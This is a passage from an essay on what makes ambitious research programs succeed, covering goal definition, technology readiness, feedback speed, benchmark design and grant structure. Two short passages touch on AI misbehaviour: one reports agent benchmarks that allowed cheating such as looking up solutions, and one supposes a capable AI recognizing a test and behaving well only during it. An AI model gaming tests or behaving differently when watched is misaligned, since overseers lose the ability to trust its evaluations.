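Clear wording doesn't guarantee a coherent goal. Merrow describes a team in Alberta whose managers asked for an oil development that would cost about 25% less per barrel than any before it and have a carbon footprint about 25% smaller. Each demand was clear, but he had no idea how anyone could meet both. Insisting on an answer to the third question would expose this problem.

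ARPA-H (2024), the US health agency modeled on DARPA, has added questions about fair access and possible misuse. The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0?* describes the original eight as still an effective framework after half a century. But long use is weak evidence that the questions work. No study seems to have compared the initial answers from many programs with what those programs achieved, so nobody can quantify how much the questions help.

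### Does early definition lock in the wrong goal?

A team that fixes its goal before it understands the problem may spend ten years producing something useless. But early planning can also stop good projects from starting by revealing their true cost. The economist Albert Hirschman used the term "Hiding Hand" for the pattern in which people underestimate the difficulties, start work they would otherwise have refused, and then find creative solutions because they have to.

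Construction of the Sydney Opera House began before the engineers had worked out how to build the roof. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, an appendix to an academic book on overruns, recounts that a jury chose Jørn Utzon's design in 1957, building started two years later, and the planners expected to finish in 1963. The building opened ten years late and far over budget, though most people in Sydney are now glad to have it.

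*What You Should Know About Megaprojects and Why* (Social Science Space, 2023) reports that Flyvbjerg rejects the Hiding Hand, the idea that unexpected benefits generally make up for unexpected costs. *Infrastructure Projects History of Understated Costs and Overstated Benefits* (Conversable Economist, 2021) describes his study with Dirk Bester of 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, which found that planners tended to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. This evidence seems decisive for roads and dams, but less so for research, where one discovery can be worth more than hundreds of failures cost and a forecast made at the start would probably have missed it.

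The objection also applies less to defining a goal than to committing money to it. Merrow argues that teams in the early stages of an oil field project often have to revisit earlier work when new information undermines their assumptions. A company can change its goals fairly cheaply while it has spent only a few percent of the budget, but changing them becomes hard once it has ordered the steel.

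Even early spending can go to the wrong questions. A European company spent more than $250 million preparing to build a plant in the Middle East, which would have cost about $7 billion, while talks about the price of its raw material dragged on. The board finally demanded an agreement and cancelled the project when none came. The local partner turned out not to have the raw material, which the company could have discovered for much less money by checking the supply.

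It makes sense to define the goal, the success test and the most dangerous unknowns early, and to plan in detail only the steps that existing knowledge supports. This works less well in discovery programs, where finding out whether the goal makes sense may be most of the work and most of the cost. The leaders of such a program need permission to change the goal, but they should say openly when they do, because otherwise they can redefine success to fit whatever they found.

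### How far the plant data carry over to research

RAND's cost equation predicts the accuracy of a budget. It doesn't predict whether a program will reach its goal, because the companies finished all 44 plants in the sample. A large overrun also doesn't mean that a project was a mistake. Merrow and colleagues point out that an innovative plant can far exceed its estimate and still cost less than the technology it replaces.

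Half of the definition index concerns the building site, which has no obvious counterpart in most research. Merrow and colleagues saw no complete equivalent even for weapons, which are much more like plants than a theory of intelligence is. Their first report, *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979), had found that poor definition was a common source of estimating errors across weapons, public works and energy plants. The tendency therefore applies more widely than the index does, though all three are things that people build to a specification.

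The plant data carry over best to the delivery parts of a research program, such as a telescope, a sequencing center or a large computer. The reasons behind the result still apply to the discovery parts, where planners also leave things out, assume convenient conditions and make hopeful guesses about what they don't know. A funder can therefore expect the budget of a vague research program to be too low, but has no equation for estimating by how much.

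## How mature the underlying science and technology are

Judging by the output of the chemical plants RAND studied, a good plan can't make up for a part that doesn't work yet. Engineers usually measure how mature a part is with technology readiness levels.

### The readiness scale

NASA introduced the scale in the 1980s to compare very different technologies. The table paraphrases the definitions in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) and applies them to the ion engine, which moves a spacecraft by firing out electrically charged atoms.

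| Level | Definition | The ion engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists observe the basic principle | Electric fields accelerate charged atoms |
| 2 | Someone proposes an application | A stream of these atoms could push a spacecraft |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments support the critical function | A beam produces measurable thrust |
| 4 | Components work in the laboratory | The parts that make and accelerate the atoms work on a test bench |
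| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | They work in a chamber that imitates space |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | A complete engine runs for over 8,000 hours in such a chamber |
| 7 | A prototype works in space | An engine propels Deep Space 1, launched in 1998 |
| 8 | The finished system passes its flight tests | The engines for the Dawn spacecraft qualify for launch |
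| 9 | The system works on a real mission | Dawn reaches the asteroid Vesta in 2011 |

NASA had a working laboratory engine by about 1960, so reaching the top of the scale took roughly another fifty years, with long pauses.

### What one missing part does to a schedule

A construction schedule relies on every part being ready by a certain date. If one part depends on an unanswered question, the people building everything around it can't finish. They can guess its size, weight and power needs and carry on, but they have to redo the work if they guess wrong. Meanwhile, the program keeps paying for its factories and staff.

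NASA planned to put a small space station called Gateway in orbit around the Moon. The station needed a thruster similar to an ion engine but more powerful, which NASA was developing in a separate project. GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* (2020) reported that the contractor was having trouble with the thruster, though the station's power module was due to launch in December 2022. If the trouble continued, NASA would have to delay the module or lower its technical requirements.

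The module reached its preliminary design review, where NASA checks whether a design is sound enough to develop in detail, in November 2021. None of its nine critical technologies had reached level 6 by then, and two still hadn't by January 2024, according to GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024). The module and thruster teams had also worked to conflicting requirements, so the thruster team had to redesign its wiring. (NASA has since paused Gateway as part of a wider change to its lunar plans.)

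The risk of delay grows quickly with the number of unfinished technologies. Suppose each new technology has a 90% chance of being ready on time, independently of the others. A program that needs two has an 81% chance of getting both on time, while a program that needs nine has a 39% chance of getting them all on time. Dubos and Saleh similarly treat a spacecraft as a portfolio of technologies whose number and uneven maturity affect the delivery date.

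An open scientific question is a worse problem for a program than a delayed component, such as a thruster, because nobody knows whether the question has a usable answer. For example, a company that built a factory for an HIV vaccine in 1985 would still have no vaccine to make, because no candidate has proved effective enough to use.

### Weapons that start before their technology is ready

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the US Department of Defense's most expensive programs, which will cost over $2.4 trillion in total. The 75 major programs, which follow the traditional route, take an average of just over 12 years to deliver a first usable version. The true average is probably higher, because this one excludes six programs that have not set a new delivery date, mostly after long delays.

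The department also has a faster route for weapons it expects to prototype or field within five years. Of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technologies, some only at level 3 or 4. GAO counts a technology as mature at level 7, or at level 6 for satellites because testing in space is difficult. GAO followed eight programs that are still on the faster route, and seven of them still have immature technologies.

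Eleven programs started without listing the technologies they depended on. One of them, the XM30 infantry fighting vehicle program, produced its list seven years after the Army put it on the fast route, and several of the listed technologies turned out to be immature.

The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, started with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full production within five years. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of maturity, because the F-15EX is an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972.

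Proven technology doesn't guarantee success either. The Air Force is fitting the B-52 bomber with commercial engines and now expects the program to take 14 years from start to first use. The Navy based its Constellation frigate on a warship that European navies already used, but the design remained unsettled for years, and in November 2025 the Navy cut the order from 20 ships to two.

### NASA's projects matured, but overruns did not go away

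GAO also tracks how many large NASA projects bring all their critical technologies to level 6 by the preliminary design review. Far more do so now than in 2010. If immature technology were the main cause of overruns, cost growth should have fallen over that period. The table gives GAO's figures for five of the years.

| Year of report | Projects at level 6 in time | Development cost growth |
|---|---|---|
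| 2010 | 4 of 14 | 13.6% |
| 2012 | 6 of 16 | 46.5% |
| 2014 | 10 of 16 | 37.8% |
| 2017 | 12 of 15 | 15.6% |
| 2020 | 12 of 17 | 30.9% |

From 2010 to 2020, there was almost no correlation (about −0.1) between the share of projects that matured their technology in time and cost growth. Cost growth fell between 2012 and 2017 as that share rose, but the 2010 portfolio had both the least mature technology and the lowest cost growth.

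A few giant projects dominate the overrun totals, so this doesn't show that maturity is useless. In 2020, the Webb telescope accounted for $4.4 billion of the $8.5 billion in overruns. GAO's *NASA* (2025) reviewed 53 projects and found that 30 had kept cost growth below 15%, while three projects in the Artemis lunar program had caused almost half of all overruns. By the time of GAO's *NASA* (2026), the Orion crew capsule accounted for almost three quarters of the current portfolio's overruns. Overruns also tend to appear years after the design review, so the maturity and cost figures for a given year partly reflect different decisions.

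The maturity figures may overstate how mature the technology is, because they cover only the technologies a project lists as critical, and a manager can leave the most worrying one off the list. The average project reported 4.9 critical technologies in 2009 but 2.1 in 2020, and two ambitious spacecraft projects, Europa Clipper and Psyche, reported none. Projects may have become less adventurous, or managers may have become more reluctant to call a technology critical. GAO notes that identifying critical technologies is subjective.

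### Readiness and delay in 28 space programs

Project-level data are clearer. Dubos and colleagues compared the planned and actual durations of 28 NASA programs that started at different readiness levels. They calculated each program's level by averaging the levels of its components, giving more weight to expensive components, and rounding down. They measured schedule slip as the extra time divided by the planned time.

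| Level at start | Average slip | Actual length of a five-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 8.9 years |
| 5 | 57% | 7.9 years |
| 6 | 20% | 6.0 years |
| 7 | 19% | 6.0 years |
| 8 | 7% | 5.4 years |

They fitted a curve to these averages:

average slip = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × level)

Each additional level therefore cuts the expected slip by about 43%. The curve accounts for 94% of the variation among the five averages, each of which comes from about six programs, but leaves much of the difference between individual programs unexplained. A second curve, for the worst slip at each level, gives about 209% at level 4 and 21% at level 8, so starting with less mature technology makes the delay less predictable as well as longer on average.

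Some programs that started at level 4 or 5 finished almost exactly on schedule. Dubos and colleagues had not expected this. They suspected the original schedules contained generous margins, but they had no data to check.

The sample is small, at 28 programs, and little independent evidence supports the numbers. Conrow, in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, examined some of the same claims but used the same programs. Averaging the levels is also a problem. Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, point out that the steps are unequal in size and can differ between technologies. Moving from level 4 to 5 may take a few months for one instrument and many years for another, so two programs with the same average can have very different amounts of work left.

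### Would the mature programs have done well anyway?

Programs with mature technology may stay on schedule because they are easier. A team launching its fifth weather satellite has mature technology, but it also has experienced suppliers, a familiar design and a modest goal, any of which could keep it on schedule. Dubos and colleagues had no measure of difficulty, so their data on the 28 programs can't separate these explanations. A better study would compare equally ambitious programs that started with technology at different levels of maturity, but no such study seems to exist.

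The slip also depends on the forecast. If two projects start at level 4 and both take nine years, the one planned for nine years has no slip, while the one planned for five slips by four years. So the result may partly reflect that people are too optimistic about immature technology, much as RAND's planners were about vague projects.

Still, there are some reasons to think the effect is at least partly real. The mechanism is simple, and engineers can often trace a delay to a particular part. The sample also probably understates the danger, because it includes only programs with a final duration and so likely omits those that NASA cancelled midway. In March 2024, for example, NASA announced that it was cancelling OSAM-1, a satellite-servicing mission whose repeated delays came partly from new technology.

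Even if maturity does cause success, funding only mature technology would eventually leave nothing to fund, because technologies need funding to get through levels 1 to 6. The military programs used the fast route largely because, as GAO acknowledges, they had no other way to get immature technologies ready for use.

### Maturing the technology first

GAO recommends that a fast program either start with only mature technologies or develop the immature ones in a separate effort. The department agreed, but the recommendation was still open when GAO published the report in July 2026. According to GAO, leading companies drop an unready technology from the first version of a product and add it to a later one.

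Developing a technology separately from the program that will use it makes delays less expensive. Three extra years on a thruster costs twenty salaries and some equipment if only a team of twenty is working on it, but the same delay can ruin the program if a thousand people are waiting to install it. A small team can also abandon a bad idea more easily before anyone has built a factory that depends on it.

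But the separate effort has to finish before the program starts. The Gateway thruster had its own project, which helped little because the module that needed it was already under way. Separation can also leave engineers working on something that no program wants, or that doesn't fit when it arrives. And it may not shorten the total wait. If a technology spends six years in a laboratory and then six in a program, the program looks twice as fast as one that did everything in twelve years, but users have waited just as long.

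Programs sometimes succeed even when they start from immature science. The best-known case is the US atomic bomb project, which broke GAO's rule. When the Army took charge of the project in 1942, nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and chemists had made only millionths of a gram of plutonium. The Army began building huge plutonium reactors anyway. In 1944, physicists at Los Alamos discovered that the plutonium from those reactors would not work in the type of bomb they had planned for it. They switched to a much harder design, which used explosives to squeeze the plutonium, and tested it successfully in July 1945.

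The Manhattan Project shows that immature science doesn't make success impossible. It is a poor model for most funders, though, because it had wartime priority and about $2 billion, and could afford to build expensive plants before it knew whether they would be useful. Germany's scientists started from much the same physics but never achieved a chain reaction.

### Judging maturity in a theoretical field

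The readiness scale begins with a principle that someone has observed, so a program still looking for its principle, or for the right definition of its subject, isn't on the scale. Yet immature theory can delay a program just as an unfinished thruster can. If researchers change a central definition, they may have to redo every theorem that depends on it.

An outsider could look for four signs that a theory is ready for others to build on:

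- Agreed definitions: in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proposed definitions of what a person can calculate by following fixed rules. The two looked very different, but Turing proved that they covered exactly the same functions. In an immature field, rival definitions give different answers and nobody can say which is right.
- Results reused by outsiders: Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication told engineers how much data a noisy line could carry, and people with no connection to him used it to design equipment. Citations are weaker evidence because many papers cite a result without needing it.
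- Standard problems: David Hilbert's list of 23 problems, which he began presenting in 1900, gave mathematicians everywhere the same targets. For most of them, specialists could agree on whether someone had found a solution, although a few were too vague to settle.
- Predictions that could have failed: in 1919 astronomers measured whether starlight bends near the Sun as much as Einstein's theory required. Pure mathematics doesn't need this kind of test, but a theory about real objects does.

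These signs are a proposal, and nobody seems to have checked whether they predict which theories will prove useful. A theory can also show some of the signs and lack others. String theory, an attempt to unite gravity with the other forces of physics, has a large body of shared mathematics that outsiders reuse, but no experiment has confirmed any prediction that sets it apart from its rivals.

A theory can show all four signs and still be wrong. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy put the Earth at the center of the universe, but they had common definitions, standard problems and fairly accurate predictions, which astrologers used for centuries. The theory was mature enough for predicting where Mars would be next month, but it would have been useless for planning a flight there.

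The signs must therefore concern the part of the theory that the program needs. Reuse by outsiders and risky predictions deserve the most weight, since a small group can easily agree on its own definitions and set its own problems. A field's lack of outside users means little after three years but counts against it after thirty. A theoretical agenda would need documented examples of all four signs to rate as strong on the three-grade scale.

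## Fast feedback and clear tests of success

A team that starts with immature science can still succeed if it learns quickly. It learns faster when its feedback cycle is short and each result shows clearly whether the idea worked.

Unclear results can cancel out the advantage of a short cycle. Suppose a team runs one trial a week and wants to know whether a change to its method helps. If the change raises the success rate from 50% to 90%, about 20 trials of each version will usually be enough to detect the improvement, and the team can run them in less than a year. If the change raises the rate only to 60%, the team needs nearly 400 trials of each version, which would take about 15 years.

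### How costs fall with practice

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labor needed for one more aircraft fell by 20% each time total production doubled. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, give typical rates of 5 to 30% for other technologies. This relationship is called an experience curve:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−α)

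A 20% fall per doubling corresponds to an α of about 0.32. If each trial counts as a unit, ten years of work at different speeds gives these results:

| Pace | Trials in ten years | Final cost, as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 10 | 48% |
| Monthly | 120 | 21% |
| Weekly | 520 | 13% |
| Daily | 3,650 | 7% |

The weekly team runs 52 times as many trials as the yearly team, but its final cost is still a little over a quarter of the yearly team's, so the returns diminish. Even so, the weekly team reaches in ten weeks the cost that the yearly team reaches in ten years.

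These figures depend on the assumption that trials cause the improvement, which is hard to establish because production and research spending usually both increase over time. Falling costs can also raise production, since a cheaper product sells more. Some researchers have found that time alone predicts the progress of several technologies. If they are right, running trials faster would help less than the table suggests.

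The figures for solar panels also suggest that something besides experience affects cost. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors give a learning rate of 20%, a doubling of production about every three years, and a 90% fall in cost over a decade. The first two figures imply a fall of only about 52%. Nuclear power plants, meanwhile, have generally become more expensive as companies built more of them.

### Parts that have to change together

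One explanation for these differences is that some designs are harder to improve piece by piece. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a simple model of this, which PNAS published in 2011. A technology in the model consists of parts, each with a cost, and inventors improve it by trial and error. Each attempt has four steps:

1. Pick a part at random.
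2. Find all the parts that a change to it would affect, including the part itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for every part in that group.
4. Keep the new versions if the group's total cost falls, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

Suppose that every part currently costs 0.1 and that a new version is equally likely to cost anything from 0 to 1. An inventor who can change one part alone has a 1 in 10 chance of an improvement. If three parts have to change together, their new costs must add up to less than 0.3, and the chance is 1 in 222. With five parts, the chance is 1 in 3,840.

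In the long run, cost in the model follows an experience curve with

α = 1 ÷ (γ × d)

where d is the number of parts that have to change together and γ is the difficulty of improving a single part. The table sets γ to 1.

| Parts that change together | Cost after each doubling of attempts | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 79% | 8 times as many |
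| 10 | 93% | 1,024 times as many |

With three linked parts, the rate is almost exactly Wright's 20%. The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate, but a technology with more parts takes longer to start improving.

In real designs, some parts have more links than others. Each part improves mainly through the smallest group that includes it, and the part whose smallest group is largest determines how fast the whole technology improves. If most parts can improve in pairs but one can improve only in a group of four, d is 4. A single bottleneck like this makes progress erratic, with long pauses and sudden jumps. Several equally bad bottlenecks produce steadier progress because their jumps average out.

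McNerney and colleagues checked the formula against computer simulations, but not against the history of real technologies, and γ is hard to measure separately. The model also assumes that inventors guess at random, while a real engineer can use science to rule out most bad ideas before trying them. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticizes such models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. This matters a lot for discovery programs, where one new principle can make thousands of trials unnecessary. The model is more useful for showing why the number of trials alone is a poor measure of feedback. A team that has to rebuild ten linked parts for every trial will learn little, even if it runs a trial every week.

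### Repeated modules and one-off projects

*Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) argues that modularity and speed decide whether an attempt to scale up succeeds. A modular design consists of units that connect in a standard way, so people can change one unit without redesigning the others. A crew building a solar farm installs the same panel thousands of times and can correct a mistake from the first row in the second. A team building a nuclear waste store may finish before it can use what it has learned, and the next site will have different rock.

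The 2026 study tests part of this claim using the costs of 11,011 projects. It classes solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines as modular from the start.

| | Modular types | All other types |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 612 | 10,399 |
| Average overrun | 12% | 54% |
| Share overrunning by more than 50% | 8.3% | 18.7% |

At the extremes, solar projects overran by an average of 1%, the Olympic Games by 157% and nuclear waste stores by 233%.

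The contrast between the two groups is partly circular. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no accepted measure of modularity, so they looked at a ranking of 23 project types by overrun and classed the four with the lowest overruns as modular. Pipelines, which make up most of the modular group, overran by 14%, while roads, at 15%, went into the non-modular group. More than half of the projects in the non-modular group are computer projects, and without them its average overrun falls to about 33%. Modularity probably helps, but this comparison can't show by how much. Overrun also measures how well people predicted the cost, which is only loosely related to how fast they learned.

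Some research is modular too. The genome laboratories cut DNA into small pieces and ran the same procedure on each, so an improved machine or chemical helped with all the remaining pieces.

### Shared tasks and hidden answers

A team can learn quickly from its own trials and still fail to convince anyone else. In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, criticized speech recognition research for relying on glamour instead of measured performance. From the mid-1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA answered this criticism by promoting what researchers now call the common-task method. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) lists its three elements as public training data, enrolled competitors with the same task, and a referee who scores their entries.

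Speech recognition systems are usually scored by their word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. On one standard set of recorded telephone calls, the best rate fell from about 43% in 1995 to between 5% and 6% in 2017, close to the rate for professional transcribers.

The referee has to keep the test answers hidden because a team that sees them can build a system that memorizes them. Even hidden answers leak if teams can submit as often as they like. If a team guesses at random on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, one entry will score about 50%, but the best of 1,000 entries will score about 55% by chance. The US standards agency NIST, which has run tests of speaker recognition since 1996, deals with this by splitting the trials. *The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2022) describes a contest in which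 a Progress subset supplies the scores on the public leaderboard, a separate Test subset determines the final results, and competitors don't know which trials belong to which.

The method's most famous success is in biology. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested whether researchers can predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. The organizers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out but not published, or will work out soon. Teams send in predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. The main score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of the protein that a team puts in the right place.

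For about a decade, scores on the hardest proteins hardly improved, and the best in 2016 was around 40. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold scored just under 60 on them in 2018, and a redesigned version scored 87 in 2020. Its median score across all the proteins in the 2020 contest was 92.4, and many specialists considered anything above about 90 comparable to an experimental result.

The long plateau is evidence that a clear test does not produce the ideas needed to pass it. But when a company new to the field had a good idea, its results in the contest convinced the specialists almost immediately.

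CASP also depended on decades of slow work. According to *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), determining one structure with X-rays can take years and cost about $100,000. At that price, the roughly 170,000 structures available to train AlphaFold would have cost about $17 billion. DeepMind could test new versions of AlphaFold quickly because thousands of biologists had already done the experiments, and few fields have an archive like that.

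A contest settles only the question its organizers score. Kohli (2026), who works at DeepMind, describes protein folding as a grand challenge that AlphaFold solved. But CASP tested only the prediction of a protein's final shape, and how the protein folds into that shape is a separate problem.

### When the score replaces the goal

A score is a measurable stand-in, or proxy, for what people want. Before anyone competes on it, a good proxy usually rises and falls with the goal. Once people try to raise the score, they look for any method that works, including ones that do nothing for the goal. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

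A contest for AI models of cells in 2025 is a well-documented example. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, wanted models that could replace a common experiment in which biologists reduce the activity of one gene and measure how the others respond. Lapierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, describes the aim as a contest in the style of CASP that would eventually lead to a breakthrough like AlphaFold. More than 1,200 teams submitted results, and the organizers scored them on three measures:

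- whether each prediction was closer to the real result for its own gene than to the results for other genes
- whether the model identified the genes that changed
- the average error across all genes

Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* explains how two of these measures went wrong. On average error, almost every model did worse than a simple baseline, and the rules set no penalty for falling below it, so teams could ignore the measure. On the first measure, a team could raise its score by making all its predicted changes larger.

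*Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported during the contest that simple transformations of the data could multiply a team's score, and that transformed random data sometimes beat the top models. The third-place team scaled its predictions to suit the first measure. The second-place team planned its entry around the fact that this measure counted about twice as much as identifying the right genes. The rules allowed this. Arc maintains that scaling alone wasn't enough to reach the top, because teams still needed real biological information to identify the right genes. But it added a second $100,000 prize, based on seven measures, which a different team won.

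A short feedback cycle doesn't protect against a bad proxy. *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge* (pablormier) describes a model that trained in minutes, so the team could try many ideas, but they complained that the field lacked biologically meaningful measures. A team in that position can find flaws in the scoring as quickly as it finds better models.

Tests of AI agents have a similar problem. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four of the agent benchmarks it used allowed some form of cheating, such as looking up the solutions. The models' developers had to patch the benchmarks before reporting scores.

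### Making a test harder to game

For the next contest, Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announced six measures and a harder task. Teams had to predict responses in cell types for which the organizers had released no response data. The public leaderboard used three cell lines, and the organizers held back three others for the final ranking.

The results, summarized in DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), showed that the models were far from the goal. When biologists reduced the same gene's activity in different cell lines, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55, but the leading models predicted responses with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89. The models captured what cells have in common but missed much of what makes each type different. An Arc adviser said the models added little to what scientists could learn by looking up the same experiment in another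 cell line.

The new scoring still wasn't perfect. In the leaderboard tests, the winning model typically predicted about 500 significantly changed genes, while the real number was usually between 22 and 44. Holding back cell lines changed the order of several teams near the top of the final ranking, but the two rankings largely agreed across all 638 teams with both scores.

Organizers can also replace a test before scores approach the maximum. The ARC Prize, which is unrelated to the Arc Institute, uses visual puzzles that AI systems have not seen before. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score on its second test rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. By then a third test was already running, in which systems have to explore an environment without being told the rules or the goal. A drawback of frequent replacement is that scores on different tests aren't comparable. It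 also gives a program's leaders another way to redefine success, so outsiders should approve any change.

A system that passes 3,000 random trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 1,000. A mathematical proof avoids this limit of sampling because it covers every case that satisfies its assumptions. But someone has to write down what to prove, and that statement can be a bad proxy too.

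### Ideas are arriving faster than tests

AI has recently made some parts of research much faster than others. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists with data on how people use AI. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. According to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

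These answers suggest that testing is becoming the slow step, but they are self-reports from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users. Most of the researchers also work for Google, which sells AI, although reporting a growing backlog is unlikely to help sell it.

Developing hypotheses faster has a limited effect when testing them is slow. If a team spends four weeks developing a hypothesis and twelve weeks testing it, it completes about three cycles a year. If AI makes developing the hypothesis instantaneous, the team completes about four. To do much better, it has to shorten the test or choose better hypotheses. AI may help it choose, since a good prediction can save it from running a pointless experiment.

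Some fields can shorten the test much more than others. A computer can check a formal proof, but biologists have to make a protein and try it in a living system to find out what it does. James Zou, a Stanford scientist who builds automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that robots are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that animal work is much harder to automate.

Checking AI output also takes up part of the time that AI saves. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking the output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

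### Goals with only one real trial

Some programs can't learn from repeated attempts at the goal. The Webb telescope had to unfold itself about a million miles from Earth, where no astronaut could repair it, and NASA counted 344 items that could each have ruined the mission by failing. If each had an independent 99.9% chance of working, the chance of all 344 working would have been about 71%.

Engineers in this position look for feedback on smaller questions by testing parts separately and rehearsing the whole sequence on the ground. They also add backups where they can. In 2018, a test that imitated the noise of a launch shook fasteners loose from the cover of Webb's sunshield. Fixing such problems contributed to the telescope's long delay, but finding them in space would have been far worse.

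Rehearsals can also mislead. NASA launched the Hubble telescope in 1990 with a mirror that its contractor had polished precisely to the wrong shape. The contractor had assembled its main measuring device incorrectly and relied on it both to guide the polishing and to check the result. Two cruder instruments had shown an error, but the staff trusted the more precise device. Hubble orbits close enough to Earth for astronauts to reach, and they installed corrective optics in 1993. A substitute test is much more valuable if it doesn't share assumptions with the thing it tests, and if the people in charge are willing to believe bad results.

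Simulation is another substitute, but it needs real results to check against. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies on computer models and laboratory experiments to judge whether its weapons still work. Its scientists can compare those models with records from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. People building something entirely new have no such records, so they can't easily tell whether their simulation has left out something important.

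Some AI safety researchers, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that aligning an AI system much more capable than people is a goal of this kind, because a serious failure might leave nobody able to try again. Others reply that researchers can run many trials on weaker systems first. The two sides disagree mainly about whether weak and strong systems fail in similar ways. If they do, trial and error could solve much of the problem in advance. But more trials of the same kind would add very little if a capable system can recognize a test and behave well only during it.

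## Grant length, freedom and tolerance of failure

A team that quickly learns its idea has failed still needs money to try another one. If failure ends the grant, a sensible researcher will avoid ideas that will probably fail, even when they are worth the risk.

### Why researchers avoid good bets

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso 2011) models a researcher who works for two periods and can either use a known method or try a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a single success makes it the better choice.

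In a simplified version, the known method produces results worth 1 in each period. The new method has a 25% chance of working, in which case it produces 3 in both periods. If it fails, it produces nothing, and the researcher returns to the known method for the second period. Whether the new method looks worth trying depends on the funder's rules:

| Funder's rule | New method | Known method |
|---|---|---|
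| Count both periods | 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.25 | 2 |
| Count only the first period | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 1 |
| End the grant after a failure | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 2 |

A longer grant doesn't help if an early failure still ends it. Over ten periods, the known method is worth 10, while the new one is worth 14.25 if the researcher keeps the grant after a failure and 7.5 if a failure ends it. Over two periods, the new method is worth trying only if a researcher who fails has at least a two-in-three chance of keeping the grant.

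Tolerating failure here means continuing to fund the researcher, not the failed idea. In the example, the researcher drops the new method after one bad result. Manso considers prompt feedback essential because researchers need it to know when to drop a method.

Researchers with secure funding may do very little. Manso proposes rewarding later success rather than early success, because early rewards encourage people to stay with the known method. Under his best contract, someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. Threatening to end the contract discourages laziness but also makes the known method more attractive, so it can help or hurt.

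Ederer and Manso, in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the idea on people who ran a simulated lemonade stand for money. Participants innovated more and performed better when their pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success than when they earned a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. This supports the mechanism, although a short game is very different from a career in science.

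*Funding Breakthrough Research at the National Institutes of Health* (Azoulay, 2015) describes a similar choice that the geneticist Mario Capecchi faced in 1980. NIH reviewers liked two of the three projects in his proposal but advised him to drop the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing that failure would end his funding. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, the NIH renewed the grant, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize. It is much harder to find scientists who took the same risk and failed.

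### The Howard Hughes investigators

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American nonprofit, chooses biomedical scientists rather than projects and encourages them to take risks. According to Azoulay, HHMI appointments lasted five years and were usually renewed at least once. Scientists who lost their appointment received two more years of funding while they looked for other support. The NIH's standard grant, the R01, paid for a specified project over three to five years, and the NIH was much less forgiving at renewal.

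*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists under the two systems. According to Nintil, a blog that published a detailed critique of the study, the sample was 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes.

HHMI selects exceptional people, so a simple comparison would mostly measure talent. Azoulay and colleagues used each scientist's record to estimate the chance that HHMI would appoint them, and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled appointees. They then compared how much each group's output changed. If HHMI scientists went from two top papers a year to four while similar prize winners went from two to three, the program's estimated effect would be one extra top paper a year.

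Compared with the prize winners, HHMI investigators published:

- 39% more papers in total
- 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations
- 35% more "flops", meaning papers with fewer citations than the scientist's least successful paper from before the appointment

They also worked with more novel keywords, changed their keywords more after the appointment, and received citations from a wider range of journals.

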